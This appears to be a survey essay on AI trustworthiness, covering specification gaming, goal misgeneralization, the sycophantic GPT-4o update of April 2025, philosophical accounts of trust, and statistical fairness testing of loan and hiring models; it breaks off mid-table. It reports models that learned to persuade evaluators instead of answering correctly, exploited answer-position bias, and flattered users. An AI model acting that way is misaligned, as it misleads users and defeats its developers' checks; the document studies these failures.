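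Reward hacking is scoring well on the objective in an unwanted way. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call it specification gaming and compare it to a student copying someone else's homework. The teacher wanted the student to learn but rewarded right answers, which copying also produces.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a case in which researchers trained language models with feedback on their answers. The models became better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. The people giving feedback wanted correct answers but could only reward answers that seemed correct to them, so training reinforced persuasive answers even when they were wrong.

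A difference between the intended and the learned objective matters more when a model works through a long task alone. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a small difference can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One remedy is to reward each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. According to the survey, the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step, and does not show that it would catch a model pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

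Goal misgeneralization happens when a model learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward had been correct throughout training, but getting the coin and going to that place had earned the same score.

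*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such a training environment ambiguous between goals. It formally defines an agent as misgeneralizing if it meets the training objective on the training cases but pursues a different goal on new ones, while keeping its abilities. The last condition excludes ordinary failures, such as getting lost in the new levels. This agent still navigated them competently but went to the wrong place.

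*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A. Every label was correct, but the models learned to favour that position instead of working out the answer, and they did the same on questions from data they had never trained on. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this, though unevenly. Because the researchers planted the pattern on purpose, the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens with ordinary data.

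Its title uses the term "reward hacking", and the boundary is blurred. Always choosing A earns full marks on those questions, much as copying does on homework. In practice, the two problems need different remedies. The people who rewarded convincing answers needed a better way to score them, whereas those who trained the coin agent could keep the score and move the coin around during training.

Moving the coin is easy once someone has thought of it, but developers can't list every pair of goals that coincide in their data. Researchers are therefore trying to use a model's training procedure to predict what it will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Large language models are trained in several stages, and the paper notes that comparatively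 little is known about how a sequence of training stages shapes behaviour in unfamiliar environments.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, shows how a model can depart from its developer's intention even when the developer has written that intention down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update, which the company released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

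OpenAI had not wanted this, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of models against their developers' published rules, cites the update as an example of a model departing from its specification. OpenAI's intention matched its written specification, but the training objective did not capture it.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with the Model Spec. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse. This is the company's own early assessment, and it published no experiment isolating the cause.

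Before release, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to check this impression. It released the update based on the positive test results and user feedback, and later said this was the wrong decision.

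In one sense, the model followed its users' intentions too closely, since those who pressed thumbs-up got more of what they had rewarded. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A person may enjoy hearing that they are right to be furious with their sister and still wish, a week later, that the model had calmed them down. The sister is affected too, but she gave no rating. OpenAI also noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and that no single default personality could suit all their preferences.

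The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over problems of this kind. The tests should catch the next sycophantic model, but they won't necessarily reveal new kinds of problems.

### Properties without an exact specification

"Sycophantic" is also hard to define. If a user's business plan is excellent, praising it isn't flattery. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that many properties people want from AI systems have no unambiguous specification.

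Sifakis, a computer scientist, distinguishes technical from non-technical systems. For a technical system, someone can state mathematically how the outputs should relate to the inputs. Examples include a chess program and a controller that receives a distance and sets a speed. A computer can check whether a temperature is below 24 degrees by comparing two numbers. A language model is non-technical because someone has to interpret its output. Even interpreting "Paris is the capital of France" requires knowing what a capital is, although an evaluator can look up whether the claim is true. Whether an answer is biased, fair or appropriate often depends on context and on the evaluator's own values, so two careful evaluators may disagree about it.

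The argument is convincing for language, but the distinction between the two kinds of system doesn't quite match the distinction between exact and inexact properties. The bank's loan model takes in numbers and produces a yes or a no, yet "fair" is still ambiguous. Suppose that 80% of applicants in one ethnic group would repay and 60% in another. A perfect model approves exactly those people. This is fair if fairness means treating creditworthy applicants in both groups alike, but unfair if it means approving both groups at the same rate. Either definition is exact enough for a computer to check, but no model can satisfy both without making mistakes about who will repay.

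Sifakis also notes that fairness criteria may conflict, and that someone has to specify which one applies, to whom and when. The bank can choose a criterion and objectively measure whether its model meets it, but the choice itself is not objective, and an applicant can prefer a different criterion without being mistaken. The more a specification relies on words like "appropriate", the more a model's conformity score depends on who judges it.

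### Does a model that acts as intended deserve trust?

The definition of trustworthiness as acting as intended suggests a simple argument:

1. Certain people intend the model to behave in a certain way in certain conditions.
2. The model reliably behaves that way in those conditions.
3. That behaviour is what the person relying on the model needs from it.
4. If a model reliably does what a person needs from it, it deserves that person's trust.
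5. Therefore, the model deserves that person's trust.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Three cases put them under pressure.

**A fraudster's tool can work perfectly.** Sifakis mentions criminals who impersonate a company executive and request a money transfer. Suppose they use a model that imitates the executive's voice and never fails. The model acts exactly as the criminals intend, but the clerk who takes the call shouldn't trust it. Premise 3 is false for the clerk, who needs callers to be who they say they are. It is true for the criminals, so the argument implies that the model deserves their trust.

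The philosophers Kelp and Simion (2024) accept a similar result in *Trustworthy AI*, although some people will find such results absurd. They argue that someone who promptly carries out a killing ordered by their boss is a trustworthy gang member, even though the act is morally abhorrent. This seems right as long as "trustworthy" means trustworthy for a task. Whether anyone should perform the task is a separate question, and Sifakis holds the criminals, not the technology, responsible for that.

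**A model can be right for the wrong reason.** A model that always picks A is never wrong on questions whose answer is always A. Premise 2 is true if the stated conditions are "questions like those in training" and false if they are "multiple-choice questions", and only the second version would be useful. One reason OpenAI gives for its models departing from the Model Spec is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

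If the cases never changed, relying on the wrong reason would not make a model less reliable. But people sometimes have intentions about which reasons a model uses. The bank wants ethnicity to have no influence on its decisions, so a model that used ethnicity would violate premise 2 even if every decision turned out well.

Sifakis argues that good behaviour in tests can't establish an AI agent's trustworthiness. When a person passes a driving test, the examiner can assume that they understand traffic rules and other drivers' intentions. Passing the same test shows only that a program can produce the right outputs under those conditions. This is a good reason to treat the program's pass as weaker evidence. But a model without humanlike understanding could still be reliable, and extensive testing in realistic conditions might justify a good deal of confidence in it.

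**A model that departs from instructions to prevent harm.** When an OpenAI model refuses to help a user build a bomb, it disobeys the user but acts as OpenAI intended. Specifying whose intentions count resolves that case, but a model that goes against everyone's instructions is harder to judge. Suppose the bank tells a language model to write to borrowers without mentioning a new fee. Neither the bank nor the developer has a rule against leaving the fee out, but the model mentions it anyway.

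The model has not acted as intended, but the borrowers may think it deserves more trust. This shows that a model can deserve the trust of the people affected without acting as the developer or the bank intended. The example is consistent with the argument, which claims only that acting as intended is enough when the behaviour is what the person needs.

Still, one helpful act of disobedience is weak evidence that the borrowers can count on the model. They can do so only if it would act the same way next time, and a model that overrides instructions on its own judgement may misjudge what is harmful. It might, for example, warn borrowers about a fee that doesn't apply to them. OpenAI wants its models to follow the order of authority even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. This makes the models more predictable, but leaves the borrowers dependent on the rules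 that OpenAI and the bank have chosen.

### Reliance and something more

Many philosophers would reject premise 4. In their survey of the debate, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trust between people as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Reliance here means expecting something to perform, not just acting on its output. One sign of the difference between trust and reliance is that people feel betrayed when a friend reveals their secret, but only disappointed when a lamp doesn't light.

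Kelp and Simion retell an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley that separates reliance from trust more sharply. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may rely on this and skip making lunch, but you have no right to feel betrayed if there are none one day, because the colleague never owed you any. Trust involves an expectation about what someone ought to do, as well as a prediction of what they will do.

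By this standard, a model that consistently does what people need is reliable but not trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi discuss several writers who draw that conclusion. Ryan argues that AI has neither the motives nor the moral responsibility that trust requires, and that people should speak of "reliable AI" instead. Bryson also worries that companies could escape liability by blaming their supposedly trustworthy systems.

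Others defend trust in AI without assuming that it has a mind. Ferrario and colleagues say that doctors trust a diagnostic system once they rely on it without continuing to monitor it. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this is more than reliance, since people rely on many things they don't monitor. Nickel says that doctors who let a system settle certain questions give it limited authority and may then expect it to work as it should. On this view, the people who built the system are obliged to make it work. This keeps responsibility with humans, but it also makes the trust look like trust in the builders.

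Part of this dispute is about what "trust" means. If it means accepting a risk because one believes a model will act as intended, then people can trust a model that has no goodwill. But the objection is also substantive, because people may be owed something that nobody intended. There are two promising ways to take account of this.

**Some benefits of goodwill can be written as testable requirements.** Patients value a doctor's goodwill partly because it leads the doctor to mention a suspicious mole during an appointment about a sore knee. A hospital can't give a diagnostic model goodwill, but the contract (what people trust the model to do) can include reporting serious findings that nobody asked about. The hospital can then test whether the model reports them.

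Unlike goodwill, an explicit contract covers only situations that someone foresaw, which is a weakness. An implicit contract can be broader, but it is harder to check and easier to dispute. A model also cannot apologise or pay compensation if it breaks a contract, so a person or organisation has to answer for it. Making them accountable seems to address Bryson's worry better than abandoning the word "trustworthy" would.

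In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions. A heart, for example, has no intentions, but it ought to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning.

An AI system can have a design function, which is what its designer meant it to do, and an etiological function, which is the benefit that explains why systems of its kind continue to exist. When the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-diagnosis system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works exactly as designed, yet nobody would call it as trustworthy as a normal system. They explain that cancer-diagnosis systems exist because they recognise tumours, so this one fails an obligation that its designer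 never gave it. If "as intended" means only "as the developer intended", the example is a counterexample to defining trustworthiness as acting as intended.

Kelp and Simion answer an objection from two other philosophers, Carter and Nyrup, about YouTube's recommendation system. The system's function is to keep people watching, and it might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which isn't its function. The harm is a reason to change the system or stop using it, but in their view it doesn't affect how trustworthy the system is.

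The account works less well for general-purpose chatbots. People keep using them partly because the answers are pleasant, so pleasing users may be part of why chatbots continue to exist. If that makes pleasing users an etiological function, it would take priority over OpenAI's design, and the sycophantic GPT-4o might count as more trustworthy than the version it replaced. Simion and Kelp could reply that useful answers are the real benefit, but they would need a way to tell which benefit explains why chatbots continue to exist. A completely new kind of system also has no history from which to identify an etiological function.

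Under either approach, the loan model may have to explain why it declined an applicant. Simion and Kelp think that credit-scoring systems probably have an obligation to be explainable, because people need to know why a lender turned them down to improve their chances. On the contract approach, the bank can add a requirement to give each declined applicant the reasons. If the bank never adds this requirement and nobody assumes it, the model breaks no contract, but according to Simion and Kelp it still fails to do something it ought to do.

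## How far may observed behaviour differ from intended behaviour?

Once a bank has decided whose intentions count and written them down, it still has to decide how closely its loan model must follow them. A model that is supposed to decline applicants from two ethnic groups at the same rate will rarely show exactly equal rates in a test, because chance alone can make them differ. The bank needs a way to tell a harmless difference from one that matters.

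The most direct method comes from D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*. They designed a calculus called TPTND, short for Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction. A calculus of this kind is a set of rules for writing proofs, in which every line has to follow from earlier ones. A tester applies its trust rule in three steps:

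1. State a, the probability with which the model is supposed to give a certain output.
2. Run the model n times and record f, the share of runs that gave that output.
3. Call the process trustworthy for that output if |a − f| ≤ ε(n), and untrustworthy if not.

The bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of which number is larger. The last symbol, ε(n), is the largest difference the tester will accept after n runs. It depends on n because a fair coin can easily land heads seven times in ten but almost never lands heads 700 times in 1,000.

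The tester has to state *a* openly but gets *f* by counting outputs, so they don't need to see inside the model. This suits a bank that buys its model from a software company and can't inspect it. By contrast, Genco and Primiero (2023), in *A Typed Lambda-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs*, represent the program itself inside the proof and run it there, which is impractical without the code.

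The calculus labels a passing result "Trust", but the result measures one output's conformity, not anyone's attitude. Statistically, it is a hypothesis test, as D'Asaro and colleagues acknowledge. The calculus adds rules for combining results. Suppose one program reads application forms correctly 98% of the time and another scores them correctly 92% of the time. If their errors are independent, both should be right about 90% of the time (0.98 × 0.92), and a tester can check the combined system against that figure.

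### Testing a die

D'Asaro and colleagues suggest setting ε(n) with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true probability. If testers repeated an experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The exact version excludes any probability that would produce a count at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a count at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

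In their example, a gambler wants to know whether an unfamiliar die is fair. The intended probability of a five is 1/6, or about 0.17. The gambler rolls the die ten times and gets five fives, so f is 0.5 and the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81. The interval excludes 1/6, so the gambler does not trust the die. A fair die would give five or more fives in ten rolls about 1.5% of the time.

The gambler then rolls it another 20 times and gets three more fives. The total is eight in 30, and the interval now runs from 0.12 to 0.46. It includes 1/6, so the die passes. (This interval stretches further above f than below it, so it doesn't quite fit the formula |a − f| ≤ ε(n). D'Asaro and colleagues simply check whether a lies inside it.)

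Passing doesn't show that the die is fair. Eight fives in 30 rolls would also fit a die that lands on five a quarter of the time, and the test ignores the other five faces. The reversal also leaves the test open to abuse. Someone who can stop rolling whenever they like the result is more likely to get the one they want, so the gambler should choose the number of rolls beforehand.

### Testing a CV-shortlisting tool

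The paper's more realistic example is a commercial program that shortlists job applicants. The employer wants half of those shortlisted to be women, to match the population. If three of the first ten are women, the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.65, which includes 0.5, so the program passes. If seven of 30 are women, it fails.

According to D'Asaro and colleagues, the program is untrustworthy if it shortlists fewer than 2 or more than 9 women in a list of 10, or fewer than 10 or more than 21 in a list of 30. The upper cut-offs appear to be off by one. The exact interval is 0.55 to nearly 1 for 9 women in 10, and 0.51 to 0.85 for 21 in 30. Both exclude 0.5, so the correct passing ranges are 2 to 8 in a list of 10 and 10 to 20 in a list of 30. These ranges are also symmetric, as they should be with a target of 50%, because 9 women in a list of 10 must be as suspicious as 1.

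The result also depends on the target. D'Asaro and colleagues show that a shortlist of ten people with three women passes against a target of 50% but fails against 70%. An employer who compares the shortlist with the general population may therefore blame the program for an imbalance among the applicants. If only 30% of the applicants were women, a program that ignored gender would tend to shortlist about 30% women, and would eventually fail against a 50% target as it shortlisted more people.

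### Small samples make passing easy

Three women in ten is the same share as nine in 30, so the program looks equally far from the target in both cases. But the first result passes, while the second fails, with an interval of 0.15 to 0.49, only because the employer has more evidence.

The main weakness of the trust rule is that it treats a lack of evidence against the model as a reason to pass it. A program that had shortlisted five men and no women would still pass, because the interval for zero in five reaches 0.52. A program whose true rate is 30% women would pass about 85% of the time in a test of ten shortlisted applicants, 41% with 30, and 2% with 100. A seller who wants a certificate therefore has a reason to test as little as possible.

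Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If 51% of 100,000 shortlisted applicants were women, the interval would run from 50.7% to 51.3%, and the program would fail over a difference that hardly anyone would mind. D'Asaro and colleagues prove that the observed frequency of a process approaches its true probability as the number of runs grows without limit. This is reassuring if the true probability is exactly a, but a real model's is usually at least slightly different, and with enough runs the rule will fail it.

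### Equivalence testing

Both problems arise because the confidence interval is used to describe the tester's uncertainty and also to set how large a difference is acceptable. Equivalence testing sets the acceptable difference separately. The tester first chooses a tolerance, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable even if it were certainly real. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance.

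*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) sets up this kind of test for differences between groups. The auditor starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and certifies the model only if the data provide strong evidence against that assumption. A small sample can't provide that evidence, so the seller no longer benefits from testing less.

The bank's written rule already contains a tolerance of two percentage points between the ethnic groups' decline rates. Suppose an improved version of the model declines 16 of the 640 majority borrowers who repaid and 4 of the 160 minority borrowers, and the bank later tests it on 12,800 majority and 3,200 minority borrowers who repaid. The approximate results, with the early version for comparison, are:

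| Test | Majority declined | Minority declined | Gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, 800 borrowers | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 | 15.7 to 29.3 | Fails |
| Improved version, 800 borrowers | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 | −2.7 to 2.7 | Undecided |
| Improved version, 16,000 borrowers | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | Passes |

In the second row, the model treated the two groups identically in the test, but with only 160 minority borrowers, the bank can't rule out a true gap of more than two points. Even the narrower 90% interval that analysts often use for this kind of test would be too wide. In the third row, the larger sample shows that a gap almost certainly exists and that it is small enough to accept. A test for exact equality would have passed the second row and failed the third.

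*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends reporting cases like the second row as "Insufficient Information" and collecting more data. The paper also points out that equivalence testing moves the burden of proof. Instead of a regulator having to show that a company's system is unfair, as in an ordinary significance test, the company has to show that any gap is within the tolerance. The paper describes this as appropriate because the company controls the system.

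That seems right for deciding whether a bank may use a model, but a regulator who wants to fine the bank should have to prove a violation. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) draws a similar distinction between audits that certify a violation, which must make few false accusations, and audits that screen for possible problems, which must miss few of them. The improved model's first test would not justify a fine or a certificate.

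### Who sets the tolerance?

The bank can use statistics to calculate how wide its interval is, but not to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. D'Asaro and colleagues leave the choice of ε(n) to the people who apply the method, and Tang and colleagues say the tolerance depends on the legal, ethical or practical context.

Some tools can choose the threshold automatically. *Evaluating AI fairness in credit scoring with the BRIO tool* (Coraglia, Genco and colleagues, 2024) describes software that compares how a model treats different groups. Users can enter a threshold or let BRIO calculate one. If BRIO calculates it, users choose high or low rigour, and BRIO sets a stricter threshold when there are more groups to compare or the groups are larger.

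The last adjustment is made because results for large groups are more precise. But it again mixes how uncertain a result is with how large a difference is acceptable. If a small ethnic group gets a looser threshold, the bank can treat its members worse before BRIO reports a problem. It would be better to keep the same tolerance for every group and admit that the evidence about the small group is inconclusive.

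Someone also has to choose what to compare the model with. Coraglia and colleagues trained a credit-scoring model on 1,000 German loan records and compared its unfairness with the differences in default already in the records. BRIO gave the model an overall risk score of 0.00584 and the records 0.00566, and the researchers judged the model fair enough because it added little to the differences in its data. This standard would allow a bank to continue any discrimination that had shaped its past records.

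The overall score also combined changes in opposite directions. The score for nationality fell from 0.01054 in the records to 0.00720 in the model, while the score for age rose from 0.00617 to 0.00946, an increase of about half. An improvement in how the model treats foreigners does not help applicants it treats worse because of their age.

Whoever sets the tolerance may have a stake in the result. Coraglia and colleagues calculated profit and unfairness at different credit-score cut-offs, and suggested that a cut-off of about 620 balanced the two well. A bank can reasonably want to know this, but declined applicants don't share in the profit. So it makes sense for a regulator, or at least someone who doesn't benefit from the loans, to set the tolerance before anyone sees the results.

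### Matching the overall rate

Even a strict tolerance constrains only the quantity it applies to. Suppose a bank expects 80% of applicants to repay and wants its model to approve 80%. Out of 1,000 applicants, the model could meet that target exactly and still be wrong about 400, by declining 200 who would have repaid and approving all 200 who would not.

The CV-shortlisting test has the same gap, because a program that picked the strongest men and the weakest women could produce a perfectly balanced shortlist. Primiero and D'Asaro (2022) acknowledge in *Proof-checking bias in labeling methods* that their version of the calculus covers only fairness of outcomes, because it compares the distribution of outputs with a reference distribution.

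It helps to test a more specific output, so the bank can replace "declined" with "declined, among minority borrowers who repaid", as in its written rule. BRIO can also repeat a comparison within subgroups, such as comparing rich men with rich women and then poor men with poor women. This may show that a difference between the sexes is really a difference in wealth, or reveal a problem that doesn't appear in the overall figures. For example, a model could decline 10% of creditworthy majority women and minority men but no creditworthy majority men or minority women. If the four groups were the same size, the decline rate would be 5% for both sexes and both ethnic groups.

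However, each division leaves fewer people in each group, so the intervals widen and more results become undecided. For a single applicant, there is no frequency to measure unless the model's output varies between runs. If it does not vary, the bank needs a different check, such as the paired check on otherwise identical applications. Researchers have begun to build such checks into this family of calculi. Ceragioli and Primiero's *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* covers fairness to individuals and to people who belong to several protected groups. *Part II* covers counterfactual fairness, which concerns what would happen if a protected characteristic were different.

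### Which direction is the error in?

The trust rule ignores whether f is above or below a, but the direction matters for bias. *Reasoning With Bias* (Manganini and Primiero, 2023) points out that random errors go in no particular direction and tend to average out in large samples, whereas bias is a systematic error against a particular group. A model that allocates something good, such as a loan or a job, does harm by wrongly denying it, while a model that identifies people for punishment, such as suspected fraudsters, does harm by wrongly identifying them.

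One solution is a tolerance with a different limit on each side. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) provides a test for such tolerances. For example, the bank could allow minority borrowers' decline rate to be up to three percentage points below the majority's but only one point above it. Majority borrowers might object, so the bank would have to justify this choice too.

Primiero and D'Asaro use a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is

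D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible output x. It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It is also asymmetric, so swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Coraglia and colleagues use it to compare a model with an ideal, where one distribution is the standard and the other is under examination. To compare two groups, neither of which is the standard, they use a symmetric measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

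The order can matter a great deal. Suppose the bank wants its model never to reveal one customer's details in a letter to another, but the model does so in 1% of letters. Primiero and D'Asaro put the observed behaviour first, which makes the divergence infinite, because the model did something with an intended probability of zero. Coraglia and colleagues put the ideal first, which makes it only about 0.01. Putting the observed behaviour first is clearly better for detecting forbidden outputs.

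But this asymmetry doesn't reflect who is harmed. If the target is 50% women, a shortlist with 30% women has the same divergence as one with 70%, whichever distribution comes first. A bank or employer that cares about the direction still needs a different tolerance for each direction or separate counts of each kind of error.

The divergence also does not account for sample size. In Primiero and D'Asaro's example, a population is one-third male, and a classifier labels 60 of 140 people as male. The divergence is 0.028, well below their threshold of 0.2, so they conclude that the classifier is fair. But the 95% interval for 60 in 140 is about 0.34 to 0.52, which excludes one-third, so the classifier would fail the trust rule in TPTND. Their threshold is very loose, since any result from 11% to 59% male would pass. They concede that they need a less arbitrary way to set it.

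### Does a retrained copy inherit trustworthiness?

Suppose the bank has a model that passes, then retrains it on a local branch's records and wants to know whether the earlier results still apply. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) calls the new model a copy of the original. A copy may use the same learning algorithm with different training data, or a different algorithm with the same data.

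They compare the probabilities that the two models give for the same person, and define four grades of trustworthiness relative to the original. All but the strictest grade require the tester to choose which outcomes are relevant. A copy is:

- **justifiably trustworthy** if it gives every outcome the same probability as the original does;
- **equally trustworthy** if it gives every relevant outcome the same probability;
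- **weakly trustworthy** if it gives every relevant outcome the same or a higher probability, and considers the same outcomes possible;
- **almost trustworthy** if it gives every relevant outcome the same or a higher probability, even if it considers different outcomes possible.

Suppose the models predict how one applicant will repay, and the bank cares most about the two kinds of default. Each copy below is labelled with the strictest grade that describes it, apart from the second, which is also weakly trustworthy:

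| Model | Repays on time | Repays late | Partial default | Full default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Justifiably trustworthy copy | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Equally trustworthy copy | 65% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Weakly trustworthy copy | 66% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Almost trustworthy copy | 80% | 0% | 13% | 7% |

A justifiably trustworthy copy meets the conditions for all the other grades, and every copy in the table is at least almost trustworthy. The two lower grades reflect a precautionary principle. In Ceragioli and Primiero's example, it may be acceptable for software that detects hepatitis to slightly overestimate the chance of a serious case if the only result is a further test.

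If a bank overestimates the risk of lending, it declines people who would have repaid. It could protect applicants by making "repays on time" the relevant outcome instead. But it can't use these grades to guard against both errors at once without requiring an exact match, because probabilities add up to 100% and one can't rise unless another falls.

The definitions also put no limit on the overestimate. A copy that gave this applicant a 10% chance of partial default and a 90% chance of full default would count as almost trustworthy, although it would be useless to the bank. The top two grades are too strict, since a retrained model will rarely reproduce any probability exactly. Every grade is relative to the original, so a perfect copy of a discriminatory model would get the top grade even though it discriminates just as much.

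These weaknesses build up when developers make copies of copies. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two models can start out identical and then drift apart through an endless series of copies, each almost trustworthy relative to the one before it. In their construction, each copy in one series moves half of the other outcomes' probability to a relevant outcome, and each copy in the other series moves a third. If both starting models give an applicant a 20% chance of default, the next two copies give 60% and then 80% in the first series, and about 47% and then 64% in the second.

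Comparing the latest copy with the original instead wouldn't catch the problem, because 80% is still higher than 20%. The bank needs to limit changes in both directions, for example by allowing no applicant's estimated chance of default to rise or fall by more than two percentage points. It should also measure those changes from the original model each time it retrains, since five successive changes of two points could add up to ten.

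## Which cases must be tested, and when do the results hold in use?

A bank that has decided how large a difference it will tolerate still has to choose which applications to test its loan model on. The 1,000 people in its first test were all past borrowers, so the bank had already approved every one of them. Even precise results from that test may not hold for the people who apply next year.

### Functional trustworthiness

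Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that nobody should certify an AI system without testing it on random cases from the setting where people will use it. They call the quality that such a test measures functional trustworthiness. Establishing it takes three things:

1. a definition of the domain of use, precise enough for someone to draw random cases from it;
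2. minimum performance requirements, which come from an analysis of the risks;
3. a test of those requirements on independent random cases.

Nobody can write a formula that gives the probability of every possible loan application, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a description in words of how to draw one random case at a time. For a medical system, it might specify the X-ray machine, how staff position the patients, and the patients' ethnicity. The bank's version might be "choose at random from all applications for personal loans of up to $25,000 that arrive between January and June, including incomplete ones". People who know about lending but did not build the model should all understand the description the same way.

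To set performance requirements, the bank has to ask what could go wrong and how often it could accept that. Risk analysts in conventional engineering usually take the likelihood of a fault as given, according to Nessler and colleagues, who want it to be a target the developer has to reach when the model is learned. Suppose the bank handles 50,000 applications a year and decides that ethnicity may change the decision in at most 50 of them. The requirement is then a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

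The tester draws the cases only after the developer has finished training. No information about them may reach the training process, whether through related examples in the training data or through what the engineers know. Nessler and colleagues call any breach of this rule cheating.

TÜV AUSTRIA, the certification company where Doms worked, was already selling a certificate based on these ideas, so it would benefit if the law required such tests. The statistical reasoning is standard, though, and this commercial interest doesn't make it less sound.

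### Intended purposes and fixed test sets

Nessler and colleagues use the example of a knife to show why an "intended purpose" alone is too vague. The knife's purpose is to cut vegetables, and its makers trained it on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. But it fails on one variety of apple, squashes bent cucumbers, and hardly works outside the kitchen. A tester can't draw a random case from a purpose as broad as "cutting vegetables". A better question is how often the knife fails when someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The answer might differ for a restaurant kitchen or a household in China.

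They also reject fixed test sets for certification, even carefully designed ones. Researchers reasonably use fixed public benchmarks to compare training methods, but a certifier wants to know how one particular model will perform in the world. If developers' income depends on how their model performs on a fixed set of cases, nobody can rule out that information about those cases will leak into training.

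A developer can overstate a model's accuracy without being dishonest. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the loan model, each correct for 92% of all applicants, and scores them on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will typically score about 93.6% by luck alone. Reporting that score as the version's accuracy would overstate it, even though every calculation was correct.

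A fixed test set is a problem mainly because it gets reused and exposed. If a tester draws 3,000 applications at random after training, keeps them secret and uses them once, the result is valid for that model. Each new version needs a new set, which makes the method expensive.

Testing a bank's lending model on fresh random samples is slow because repayment takes years. The bank has to choose between recent cases whose outcomes aren't known yet and old cases whose outcomes are. Fresh random samples work much better for checks with an immediate result, such as comparing the model's decisions on pairs of applications that differ in only one detail.

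Nessler and colleagues also dismiss rules about training data. Even if a bank trains its model on a representative set of borrowers, some borrowers will affect the model more than others, so only a test of the finished model can show whether it treats people fairly. They go too far when they call restrictions on training data "at best futile". A model that has seen no minority borrowers is likely to be poor at judging them, and catching this before training takes less work than catching it afterwards.

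They criticized the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the EU AI Act for demanding a lot of documentation but no testable level of quality. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 partly addresses this criticism. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and it requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It also defines a system's intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use. The original 2021 proposal already contained versions of the testing requirement and this definition, so the criticism was somewhat overstated from the start.

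But the Act doesn't set the thresholds. It requires test data to be "sufficiently representative". Nessler and colleagues consider that phrase meaningless unless the data is a random sample from a well-defined distribution, drawn after training, which the Act doesn't require. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, so how far their criticism applies now depends largely on those standards.

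### How many cases are needed?

Nessler and colleagues say that high confidence takes many cases but give no formula. For rare failures there is a simple one. Let p be the model's true failure rate. If the cases are independent, the probability that the model gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5%, because a clean result would be even less likely at any higher rate:

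(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 2,995 cases without a failure, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) is 2,994.2.

Suppose the bank runs the paired check on random applications and counts a failure whenever the decision changes with the ethnicity-related detail. Suppose also that one small ethnic group makes up 2% of applicants. If the bank finds no failures at all, it can draw these conclusions:

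| Clean cases | Number | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants, small test | 1,000 | 0.3% |
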